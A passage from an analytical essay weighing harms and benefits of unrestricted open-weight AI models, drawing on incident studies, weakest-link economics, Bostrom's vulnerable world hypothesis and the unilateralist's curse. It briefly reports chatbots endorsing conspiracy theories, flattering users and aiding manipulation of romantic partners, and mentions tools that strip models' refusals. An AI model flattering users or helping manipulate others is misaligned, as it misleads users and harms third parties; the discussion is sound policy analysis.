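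Neither count measures how much harm was done, since each incident counts once whether it affected one person or a million. Severity scores might help, but *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) notes that curators of one of the main databases often rate the same incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a standard report form with separate boxes for the number of users and the number of non-users affected. If organisations adopted it, researchers would no longer have to work out these numbers from news stories.

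### Harms mostly to the user

The best figures on harm to users come from the companies that run the chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so the first group had roughly 560,000 people and the other two had roughly 1.2 million each. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added together. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts weekly users at more than a billion, which would raise all three numbers by at least a quarter if the rates had stayed the same.

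OpenAI obtained the estimates by flagging conversations that matched definitions it had reviewed with outside clinicians. It accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The conditions are so rare that if the system wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, most of the 0.07% would be people with no such symptoms.

The estimates also count people in distress whether or not a chatbot harmed them. Some would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have received useful help. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

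In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what chatbots do to their users. They used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. These are mostly rates of potential harm, since the researchers rarely saw what happened afterwards. They did find users who had acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had drafted.

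Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This casts some doubt on premise 1, that users are the best judges of their own interests. A man who comes to believe a flattering falsehood may bear all of the consequences (a borne share close to 1), but he is unlikely to notice that anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues allow for another explanation, that some people do want to hand over their decisions.

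Even in this class, other people bear some of the harm. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 studies, lists violence alongside suicide and hospitalization among the reported outcomes, although such a collection is weak evidence of how often they occur. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had Claude write all of their romantic messages and advise them on timing and psychological manipulation, none of which the recipients had chosen.

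Companies already treat harm to the user differently from harm to others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that staff review conversations in which users plan to hurt others and may report an imminent threat to the police. At the time of writing, OpenAI did not report cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Nobody can review or report conversations in this way when a person runs a model on a private laptop.

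These figures all come from hosted chatbots with alignment tuning, which companies can keep improving. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. An unrestricted model may do worse with vulnerable users, since somebody has altered it to go along with more requests, but neither company's data can show whether it does.

### Harms to identifiable people

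When someone uses AI to make a sexual image of a classmate, the classmate bears nearly all of the harm. The best estimate of how often this happens comes from a poll of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In that poll, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. A survey includes victims whom a count of news stories would miss, but it still misses anyone who does not know about the images or does not want to talk about them.

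Open models play a clear part in this abuse. Li and colleagues found that whenever a report identified the "nudify" tool (software that undresses people in photographs), its makers had built it on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. They suspect the same is true of most of the worst applications. But Stable Diffusion generates images, and most of the debate about unrestricted models concerns models that generate text. The finding shows that some people use open weights for abuse when a model is good at it, but it does not show that unrestricted chatbots lead to similar abuse.

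Hosted models can also be used to harm others on a very large scale. According to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, a rate that would yield about 160,000 in a day. Grok's owner ran it as an online service and could have blocked those requests, so a company's control over a model protects other people only if the company uses that control.

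The figures on child sexual abuse material are much poorer. Bengio and colleagues report that schools have found pupils using nudify apps on their classmates, mostly girls, and that the number of reported incidents is rising, but they consider the overall prevalence unclear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents of all kinds involving children. It warns that frequencies in such a collection do not measure how often such incidents happen to children in general.

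There is no reliable total for AI-assisted fraud either. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and ordinary people who sent smaller amounts because they took a cloned voice for a relative's. In one study they cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Victims are often too embarrassed to report the crime, and companies want to protect their reputations, so there must be more cases than are recorded. People can use the same methods for blackmail, bullying and fake recordings of someone saying something offensive.

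It is usually impossible to say what share of these crimes involved an unrestricted model. Investigators struggle to trace fake content to the person who made it, especially if that person used an open-weight model. The cases where the model is known are therefore a poor guide to the rest.

### Harms spread over many people

In 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the American stock market, and many investors each lost a little. Harms of this kind are the hardest to trace to the person responsible, because no single victim has lost enough to pursue the matter.

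*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among companies. It compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed for American investors. Of the incidents that harmed society, 78% were of a type that the company never mentioned, before or after the incident. The figure was 41% for incidents that harmed individuals or organisations. This is probably because people who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, which costs the company money, while harm to the public at large rarely gives anyone a claim. But the researchers could not observe these costs, so some companies may have paid for such harms without disclosing them.

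The same explanation applies to fraud. In 42% of fraud cases, companies never disclosed the relevant risk. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the law that shields platforms from liability for what others post. A platform that carries a deepfake advertisement for a scam bears little of the loss when its users are cheated out of their savings.

It is uncertain how much damage AI disinformation does. Bengio and colleagues review many experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's beliefs, but find little evidence about its effect outside the laboratory. Reaching a large audience may be harder than making up a false story. An unrestricted model helps most with disinformation by letting users avoid a company's monitoring, so the cases that succeed in avoiding it are the least likely to appear in anyone's figures.

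The victims of attacks on shared systems, such as hospital networks or widely used software, are easier to identify, but one attack can affect thousands of people. Much of the evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' analyses of their own services. These analyses cannot cover attackers who run downloaded models.

The public record on mass-casualty weapons consists mainly of capability tests and alleged plots. Gomez and colleagues include one such plot, involving the poison ricin, among the ten incidents they use to test reporting rules. We can't calculate a useful average from this record. A low number of deaths so far is reassuring, but it mostly reflects the use of models weaker than the current ones.

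Many small harms can also add up to a large one. California's rules for reporting AI incidents apply to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues object that this misses cases like Grok's, where each image may be a moderate harm but the total is severe. The objection also matters for premise 2, because a user who makes one fake image is responsible for one victim, and no individual user intends or even notices the total.

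### How much ordinary use the premise covers

None of these studies used a representative sample of AI use to assess who would bear the harm if something went wrong, so any answer involves some judgment. Hosted chatbots are the best starting point. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% signs of suicidal thoughts, so serious danger to the user is rare. Neither OpenAI nor Sharma and colleagues set out to count danger to others, but somebody who asks for help with a recipe, a language exercise or a holiday plan can hardly hurt anyone else with the answer.

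Premise 2 therefore probably holds for the large majority of uses. It is less reliable when people use AI for work that others depend on. Several lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. Some received a reprimand, but their clients and the courts also lost time and money. The premise fails almost completely when a user aims the output at someone else or releases something that affects a shared system.

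Most of the harm from AI use may fall on people other than the user. Li and colleagues' results suggest this for reported incidents, and the severe harms with the most victims also fall mostly on others. Critics can therefore be right that self-interest does little to prevent most of the damage, even if advocates are right that nearly all users harm nobody.

Even less can be said about downloaded models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to collect more. Very little evidence about what people do with these models has appeared since.

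*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), by Lee, Howison and colleagues, is one of the few studies of such users. They collected 52,518 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, and read a sample closely. Members wanted privacy, a model that no company could change or withdraw, freedom from what they saw as censorship, and a chance to experiment. The steep learning curve and the better performance of closed models discouraged many of them.

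These ordinary motives support the advocates' picture of the typical user. But people planning a crime are unlikely to discuss it on a public forum. The posts also end in January 2025, before a free tool made it easy to remove a model's refusals, so the study covers a more technical group than the people who can use such models now.

Rates of harmful use on hosted services can't substitute for rates on unrestricted models. People whose requests ChatGPT refuses have more reason than most to look for an unrestricted model. They include novelists and security researchers as well as fraudsters, but the harmful share of use could easily be higher than among ChatGPT's users in general, though nobody knows by how much.

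### Benefits that reach other people

A full account of how AI use affects others has to include benefits as well as harms. When a programmer uses a model to repair shared software, other people are safer, though they had no more choice in that use than the victim of a deepfake has in its creation.

Research on open models also benefits people who don't use them. Lee and colleagues report that scientists have used open models to audit training data, develop training methods that make models safer, and discover how easily safeguards break. Others have found ways to run models faster and adapt them at lower cost. Companies with closed models can adopt these methods, so some of the benefit reaches customers who have never downloaded a model.

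Competition is a further benefit. NTIA argues that open weights allow organisations with fewer resources to take part in AI development and reduce the market power of a few large developers. If this lowers prices, even people who use only hosted services will pay less. An economist would count only the additional uses that become affordable as a net gain to society, because suppliers lose what existing customers save. Patients also gain some privacy if their hospital analyses its records on its own machines.

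These benefits are even harder to count than the harms. Incident databases include data thefts, but not the thefts that were prevented because somebody fixed the flaw in time. Anyone who compares harms and benefits using public records will therefore underestimate how much open models help other people.

Restrictions therefore also harm people other than the user. When a model refuses to help a security researcher, the researcher loses an afternoon, but thousands of people may be left with vulnerable software. This is a better argument for wide access than the one from self-interest because it does not need premise 2.

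The benefits above are a weaker argument for removing refusals, because most of them require only open weights or low prices, and a model that still declined to help with poisons could provide them just as well. The clearest exceptions are testing safeguards and probing software for weaknesses, which a cautious model often cannot distinguish from an attack. But refusals on open-weight models don't last, so a government that wants the benefits of open weights has to accept some unrestricted models too.

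### A positive total and a rare catastrophe

Suppose, using invented figures, that unrestricted models bring the world a net benefit of $100 billion a year after subtracting the harm from fraud, deepfakes and ordinary cyberattacks, and that each year there is a one-in-200 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from catastrophes is $50 billion a year, which leaves an expected gain of $50 billion. The advocates would be right that benefits exceed harms on balance, but a catastrophe would still occur about once every 200 years, and its victims might have had no share in the benefits.

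If the catastrophe would cost $30 trillion instead, the expected loss rises to $150 billion a year and the total becomes negative. But daily life would probably look the same in both cases. There is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and during those years people would see a benefit of $100 billion a year and a moderate amount of crime.

A good record so far is therefore evidence about ordinary harms, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. Better incident databases would not change this. To know which of the two worlds they live in, people would have to estimate the likelihood and severity of something that has not happened yet.

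## When does safety depend on the single worst user?

Safety depends on the single worst user when one person can do all the damage alone and nobody else's restraint can make up for it. If one person releases a contagious virus, for example, it doesn't help that millions of others chose not to. This is a weakest-link harm, meaning that its size or occurrence depends on the least restrained user rather than the average one. Most harms, such as those from speeding, are roughly the sum of what everyone does, so one speeding driver makes a city's roads only slightly more dangerous. Premise 3, that destructive aims are rare, gives little protection against weakest-link harms, because even if very few people have such aims, one of them can be enough to cause the harm.

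### Three ways that people's efforts combine

Economists approached this problem by studying public goods such as flood defences, which protect everyone in a place whether or not they helped build them. Jack Hirshleifer described three rules for how individual efforts combine into a shared result, and returned to them in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985). Under the sum rule, everyone's efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest does.

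His example of a weakest link was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. If nine residents build dykes ten feet high and the tenth builds nothing, the average height is nine feet, but the island still floods.

Catastrophic misuse resembles Anarchia if we think of each user's restraint as a stretch of dyke. For the attackers it is a best-shot problem, since the catastrophe happens if the most capable of them succeeds. Fraud is much closer to the sum rule. Twice as many fraudsters steal about twice as much, so one more or less hardly changes the total.

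Hirshleifer also allowed for intermediate cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum rule, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest-link rule. An attack on widely used software probably falls between the two, because a single intruder can do a lot of damage but seldom all the damage possible.

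The dykes are a less perfect example than they seem. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a nervous resident can build a dyke around their whole property, including the inland side, and stop depending on the neighbours. On a square island split between two people, this means building three lengths of dyke instead of two. The residents together then build five lengths where four would protect the whole island, which is wasteful but may be better than risking a flood.

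People can therefore avoid depending on the weakest link if they can protect themselves separately. A hospital can disconnect its most important machines from the internet, so that a careless neighbour matters much less. Separate protection against an airborne disease is far harder, because it would have to cover every person or household for as long as the danger lasted.

### Why identical users would be careful enough

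One result in this literature helps advocates of unrestricted models. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of many programmers and administrators. He found that if these people are all alike, self-interest leads them to take the right amount of care under the weakest-link rule, however many there are.

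To see why, suppose that each of *n* people gains *v* if the system works and pays 1 for each unit of care. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the system works when the lowest level of care is *x*. If everybody takes the same care, the group's net gain is

*n* × *v* × *r*(*x*) − *n* × *x*

A single person who expects the others to match their level of care has a net gain of

*v* × *r*(*x*) − *x*

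When safety depends on the least careful person, the group's gain is *n* times the individual's, so the same level of care is best for both. Nobody can benefit by leaving the work to others, because anyone who slacks lowers safety for everyone, including themselves. Under the sum rule, safety depends on everyone's combined care, so people can benefit from leaving the work to others. Each person stops when more care is no longer worth it to them, even though everyone else would benefit from it, and the shortfall grows with the size of the group.

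So weakest links don't always defeat self-interest, but people do need some coordination, because those who expect others to take no care have no reason to take any themselves. Varian thinks the best of the possible outcomes is likely, and shows that it is the only one if people act in turn and can see what those before them did. Barbieri and Malueg, however, find in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that if people know only their own costs of contributing, even the best outcome falls short of what is achievable, although everyone's costs come from the same distribution.

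The objection to unrestricted models therefore holds only if users differ. In Varian's model, the person who benefits least from reliability relative to the cost of care determines how reliable a weakest-link system is. Suppose the system works with probability 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the lowest level of care anyone takes, and each unit of care costs 1. Someone who values a working system at 100 would choose enough care to make it 99% reliable, while someone who values it at 2 would stop at 50%. If 999 people of the first kind share the system with one of the second, it will be 50% reliable, although about 99% would be best for the group. If the last person doesn't value safety at all, they will take no care, the system will never work, and the other 999 will have no reason to take care either.

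Varian shows that when people differ in how burdensome they find precautions, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to contain someone even less willing to take care. Under the sum rule, adding people makes the system more reliable, because a larger group is also likely to contain someone unusually willing. The signatories of the July letter on open weights relied on this second effect when they argued that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. A wide release has both effects, because it reaches the best bug hunters as well as the worst attackers.

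### Which liability rule suits a weakest link

Varian also asked which legal rule would make people take the right amount of care when they differ. Unlike strict liability, a negligence rule makes people pay only if they take less care than the standard set by a court. He found that negligence works in the weakest-link case and that strict liability, in general, does not.

Strict liability discourages people from taking care because it compensates them for their losses. If my neighbour must pay for all my losses in a flood, I have no reason to maintain my own dyke. That may be harmless under the sum rule, where it is most efficient for the person with the lowest costs to do all the work, but under the weakest-link rule everyone has to do their part. A negligence rule achieves this because anyone who falls below the standard while the others meet it makes the whole system less reliable and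 must pay for the others' losses, which costs more than complying. People also know from the standard what level of care to expect from one another, which solves the coordination problem.

This result favours a common standard of care for everyone who handles a model, including those who modify and host it, over a rule that makes the developer liable for everything. But it applies best to moderate harms, since nobody would be careless about a pandemic just because they expected compensation. Like any liability rule, a common standard also does little about users who are anonymous, unable to pay damages or set on causing a catastrophe.

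### One success among many users

The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let *N* be the number of users, *q* the fraction who would try to cause a catastrophe, and *c* the chance that any one of them succeeds. A randomly chosen user then causes a catastrophe with probability *q* × *c*, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − *qc*)^*N*. When *qc* is tiny, the chance of at least one success is very close to

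1 − e^(−*Nqc*)

where *Nqc* is the number of successes to expect.

Suppose that 100 million people use unrestricted models and that each has a one in 10 million chance of being malicious, which makes ten attackers on average. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if each attacker has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and 63% if each has one chance in ten. About 99.99999% of users are harmless in both cases, so the advocates' observation that most people are not "Bad Guys", as Howard puts it, is compatible with either result. Choosing between them requires good estimates of *q* and *c*, which are hard to get.

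The risk also accumulates over time. If the same 1% risk recurs every year with a new set of attackers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 39%.

Some attackers could succeed without the model, so not all of this risk is due to it. The marginal risk of the release is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. For example, if ten attackers act independently and the model doubles each one's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 500, the chance that at least one succeeds rises by about one percentage point.

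Millions of people will include a few dangerous ones, but advocates can rightly reply that more users also mean more benefits. In the example, if a catastrophe costs $10 trillion and each attacker has one chance in 1,000 of causing it, the expected harm is $1,000 per user, whether there are a million users or a billion. A release is worthwhile if the average user gains more than that. A large number of users can make a catastrophe likely even when nearly everyone is harmless, but that alone doesn't mean the costs exceed the benefits. If each attacker's chance is one in ten, though, the expected harm is $100,000 per user, far more than most people could plausibly gain.

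The formula also assumes that the attackers' chances are independent, but the attackers have a lot in common. If today's models can't guide one amateur through the necessary laboratory work, they probably can't guide any of the ten. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the method works for all the attackers, and that otherwise it works for none. Each attacker still has a 10% chance of success. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 63% to 10%, but if one happens, all ten attackers succeed.

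Most of our uncertainty about *c* is probably of this shared kind. It is therefore better to estimate first how likely the models are to be good enough, and then how many people would use them. It would be a mistake to take a rough guess that an attacker has a 10% chance, multiply it by ten attackers and conclude that disaster is more likely than not. The risk at any one time is smaller than the simple formula gives, but it could rise very quickly when a new model makes the method work.

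### How long a civilization could last

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applied similar mathematics to the survival of civilization. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, was arguing that people who worry about a murderous superintelligence should worry more about the humans who may soon be able to do the same thing. Suppose that *E* people are each able to end civilization and that each has a probability *P* of doing it in any given year. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is then

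*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

The median survival time, when this chance has fallen to one half, is about 0.7 / (*EP*) years.

Sotos gives the example of a world with 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to do it, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. The median survival time is 231 years. With 30,000 such people it is 23 years, and putting 180,000 into the same formula gives less than four years. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low.

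In a world with 3,000 capable people, one more shortens the median by only 28 days. Sotos uses this to argue that a single superintelligence might add little to the existing danger. For unrestricted models, the change in *E* is more relevant. He expects specialised "savant" software, which outperforms people in only one or a few fields, to give more people the ability to make dangerous microbes. If a freely available model raised their number from 3,000 to 30,000, the median would fall by about 208 years.

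*P* can differ from person to person. As long as no one's *P* is above about 0.1, someone three times as dangerous as the others counts as three people. The overall risk depends on the sum of everyone's *P*, and a few very dangerous people could account for nearly all of it.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions make the conclusion look firmer than it is:

- It counts only people who are fully able to end civilization. A molecular biologist who knows most of the steps doesn't count, and nobody knows whether the true number is 30,000 or zero. Publishing papers in the right field is poor evidence of such an ability.
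- *P* has to cover both the chance that someone tries and the chance that they succeed. If only one attempt in 100 worked, a *P* of one in a million would require one capable person in 10,000 to try each year. Among 30,000 people that is three attempts a year, and the world would surely notice some of the failures.
- The people have to act independently. If they work in groups of ten, and nobody acts without their group, there are only a tenth as many decisions to worry about. But people also imitate one another, so a publicised attack could make others more likely.
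- *E* and *P* stay the same forever, so nobody learns anything from failed attempts or improves the defences.

The last assumption does the most to make doom inevitable. With a constant annual risk of 3%, civilization is certain to end eventually. If people managed to halve that risk every ten years, there would be a 65% chance that the catastrophe never happened. If *E* grows faster than defences improve, the prospects are worse than in Sotos's example.

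*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) uses this reasoning to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations when there ought to be many. It proposes that every species advanced enough for space travel soon works out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos's formula could also explain the silence, since only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left after 80 median lifetimes. But the silence has many other possible explanations, including that life is very rare, so we can infer almost nothing about *E* or *P* from it.

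### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The best-known version of the worst-user argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known in advance that this was impossible. The government might have tried to keep the secret by closing university physics departments, but somebody would have leaked or rediscovered it, and the government could not have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and that in the better scenarios a harsh police state would have saved the rest.

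Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that we will draw it if technology keeps developing. Civilization would then almost certainly suffer devastation unless it had much stronger policing or global government than it has now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

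Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would use such a weapon even at high cost to themselves. They might be fanatics, extortionists, people with delusions or people who just want to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. Deterrence doesn't work on them, so everyone else is safe only as long as they can't get one.

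The danger depends on how destructive a weapon is as well as how easy it is to make. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years. The disease is a pure weakest-link harm, while nuclear bombs are closer to Hirshleifer's sum rule, because hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city to do comparable damage.

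Bostrom contrasts both with a much worse version of global warming, in which billions of ordinary people each do slight damage for their own convenience. If only one driver in a million chose to drive, nobody would need to worry about the climate. Incentives that influence ordinary people, such as a carbon tax, can therefore solve a problem like global warming, but they hardly affect the apocalyptic residual.

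He also describes a period in which a new weapon is still hard to make. If only experts in a particular kind of laboratory could make it, employers could screen them closely and gain a few years to prepare defences. An unrestricted model that gave amateurs the same ability would end that period early. The thought experiment can't show whether any current model could do so.

### Whether fewer attackers would mean less risk

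Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk that they devastate civilization by only 5% or 10%, rather than by half. He reasons that nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, ten or thousands, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely.

His arithmetic is correct. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, which is 3.9 factors of ten above one. Halving it to 4,000 takes away 0.3 of a factor of ten. This matters only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, so the halving removes about 0.3 / 3.9, or 8%, of the risk.

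But that result depends on the residual being large and able to act. If a single success is enough and the expected number of successes is small, halving the number of attackers does halve the risk, or very nearly. The formula for at least one success shows how this changes:

| Expected successes | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with half as many attackers | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
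| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Bostrom's claim is therefore true only if many people have both the wish and the means to cause mass death. He has reason to assume that many do, because he is discussing what happens after someone has invented a technology that destroys civilization by default (a "black ball"). We have no such reason in the case of present AI models. Nobody has yet used one to cause mass death, which suggests that the expected number of successes has been small.

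The value of an imperfect safeguard depends on how many attackers would succeed without it. If ten would succeed, a safeguard that stopped half of all attackers would be nearly useless, because about five would still succeed. If the expected number of successes is 0.01, the same safeguard would be about as good as halving the number of people who want to kill. People often argue that safeguards are pointless because determined attackers will get around them, but this argument only works if catastrophe is close to certain without safeguards, which is a strange thing for an advocate of unrestricted models to assume.

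### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a blog post written soon after a draft of Bostrom's paper appeared, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving in this direction. He had yet to see data showing that it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage with any of the usual examples (guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking), although many people in the technology industry say that it is.

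*Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes two people who had looked for a trend in how much damage small actors can do. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. His index of weapon lethality rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

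This is useful evidence against the idea that technology automatically gives individuals more destructive power. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might remove the need for a large team. A model that could do the work of several specialists would give one person some of the abilities that used to require an organisation. A record of past damage, like a database of AI incidents, also provides little evidence about very rare events.

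Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, examines a related argument, that if easy mass destruction were possible, it would already have happened. He thinks this works for things that could happen by chance, but not for things that people have to design. Over billions of years, nature has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, but someone who understands chemistry can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with carbon dioxide for air and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they learned enough chemistry, any of them could start one that burned across the planet.

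Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire abilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing. He says he implicitly believed it for most of his life, but he now takes the alternative seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive research can be the right policy forever. Many positions lie between the two. The worst-user argument doesn't require a technology that ends civilization, since a weapon that let one person kill a million people would be bad enough.

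Hanson also objects to how Bostrom discusses policy. Bostrom considers stabilising a vulnerable world by having everyone wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that uploads everything they do for computers to check. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides because he thinks people already know them. Hanson replies that futurists should look for new dangers of strong government as hard as they look for new reasons to want it, and warns that "bad cases make bad law". An extreme but unlikely catastrophe can justify nearly any restriction if nobody weighs it against the extreme but unlikely tyranny the restriction might lead to.

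This criticism is fair, and it is close to Howard's fear of concentrated power, but it applies to only one remedy. If a single user really could kill millions, everyone else's good intentions would still offer no protection.

### When the user means well

A weakest link does not have to be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everybody and can each act alone. Each member honestly estimates whether an action would do more good than harm. A harmful action will still go ahead if a single person overestimates its value badly enough, which is more likely in a larger group.

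If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the action to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the paper's main example, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, which makes *p* about 16%. The chance that someone makes the mistake is then about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. When an action is more obviously harmful, a small group is unlikely to include someone who takes it, but a large group may still be likely to. If the harm is three times the typical error, *p* is about one in 740, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people goes ahead is 74%.

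In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a few European rabbits into Australia for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also describe how the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. About four governments are thought to have already known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret.

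Releasing an unrestricted model is a decision of this kind, because any one of many people can make it and nobody can reverse it. 10a Labs found 1,055 accounts producing altered models. If a developer published the weights of a model whose refusals were too dangerous to remove, and the owner of each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly thinking it safe to remove them, there would be a 65% chance that at least one owner went ahead. A well-meaning user who discovers something dangerous with a model's help and publishes it as a warning could make the same mistake.

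As a remedy, the paper proposes a principle of conformity, under which people should be less willing to act alone when others could act but haven't. They can share their reasons with the others, demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing law. In one version of the model, each person should act only if the benefit seems at least 0.54 times as large as the typical error when two people could act, and at least as large as the typical error when four could.

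Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always followed the principle of conformity, since much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on this concession. It lists Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others who did great good by acting alone, and argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already do more than enough to discourage such action. The problem also occurs in reverse. If any one of several people can block a project, good projects will fail too often, because somebody will overestimate the danger. A system in which a developer, a host and a regulator could each veto a use of AI would therefore block too many good uses.

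Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, sensibly distinguishes cases by whether society can catch an individual's mistake before it does much damage. Society usually can. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug can safely pass it on, because years of testing will follow. The curse is serious where no such checks exist, which he thinks is most likely with new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

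The forum post makes a similar exception for weapons technology, but adds that its dangers are so well understood that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. That seems right for the final step of an attack, since hardly anyone would release a deadly virus in the mistaken belief that it would do good. It is less convincing for earlier steps, such as publishing a method or removing a capable model's refusals, because someone who does these things may sincerely believe that openness makes everyone safer.

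## How many people would try to cause mass harm?

Very few people have ever tried to kill large numbers of strangers with a biological or chemical weapon, and most of those who tried failed. This is the best evidence for premise 3, that destructive aims are rare. But the record comes from a time when such weapons were very hard to make. The worst-user argument depends on how many people would try if a model made it easy, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

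### The record of attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected the end of the world, is the usual example of how hard it is to cause mass harm. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and a staff of recruited scientists. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

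Larger groups have done no better. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population bigger than New York City's, yet it produced only weak mustard gas. Its predecessor in Iraq added chlorine to bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions, not the gas, killed the victims. Militants in Britain, Germany and India tried to make the poison ricin but never got as far as using it.

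Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the Global Terrorism Database for attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. They found 33 worldwide, which killed nine people and injured 806. At least 24 of the attacks killed nobody, since nine deaths can come from at most nine attacks.

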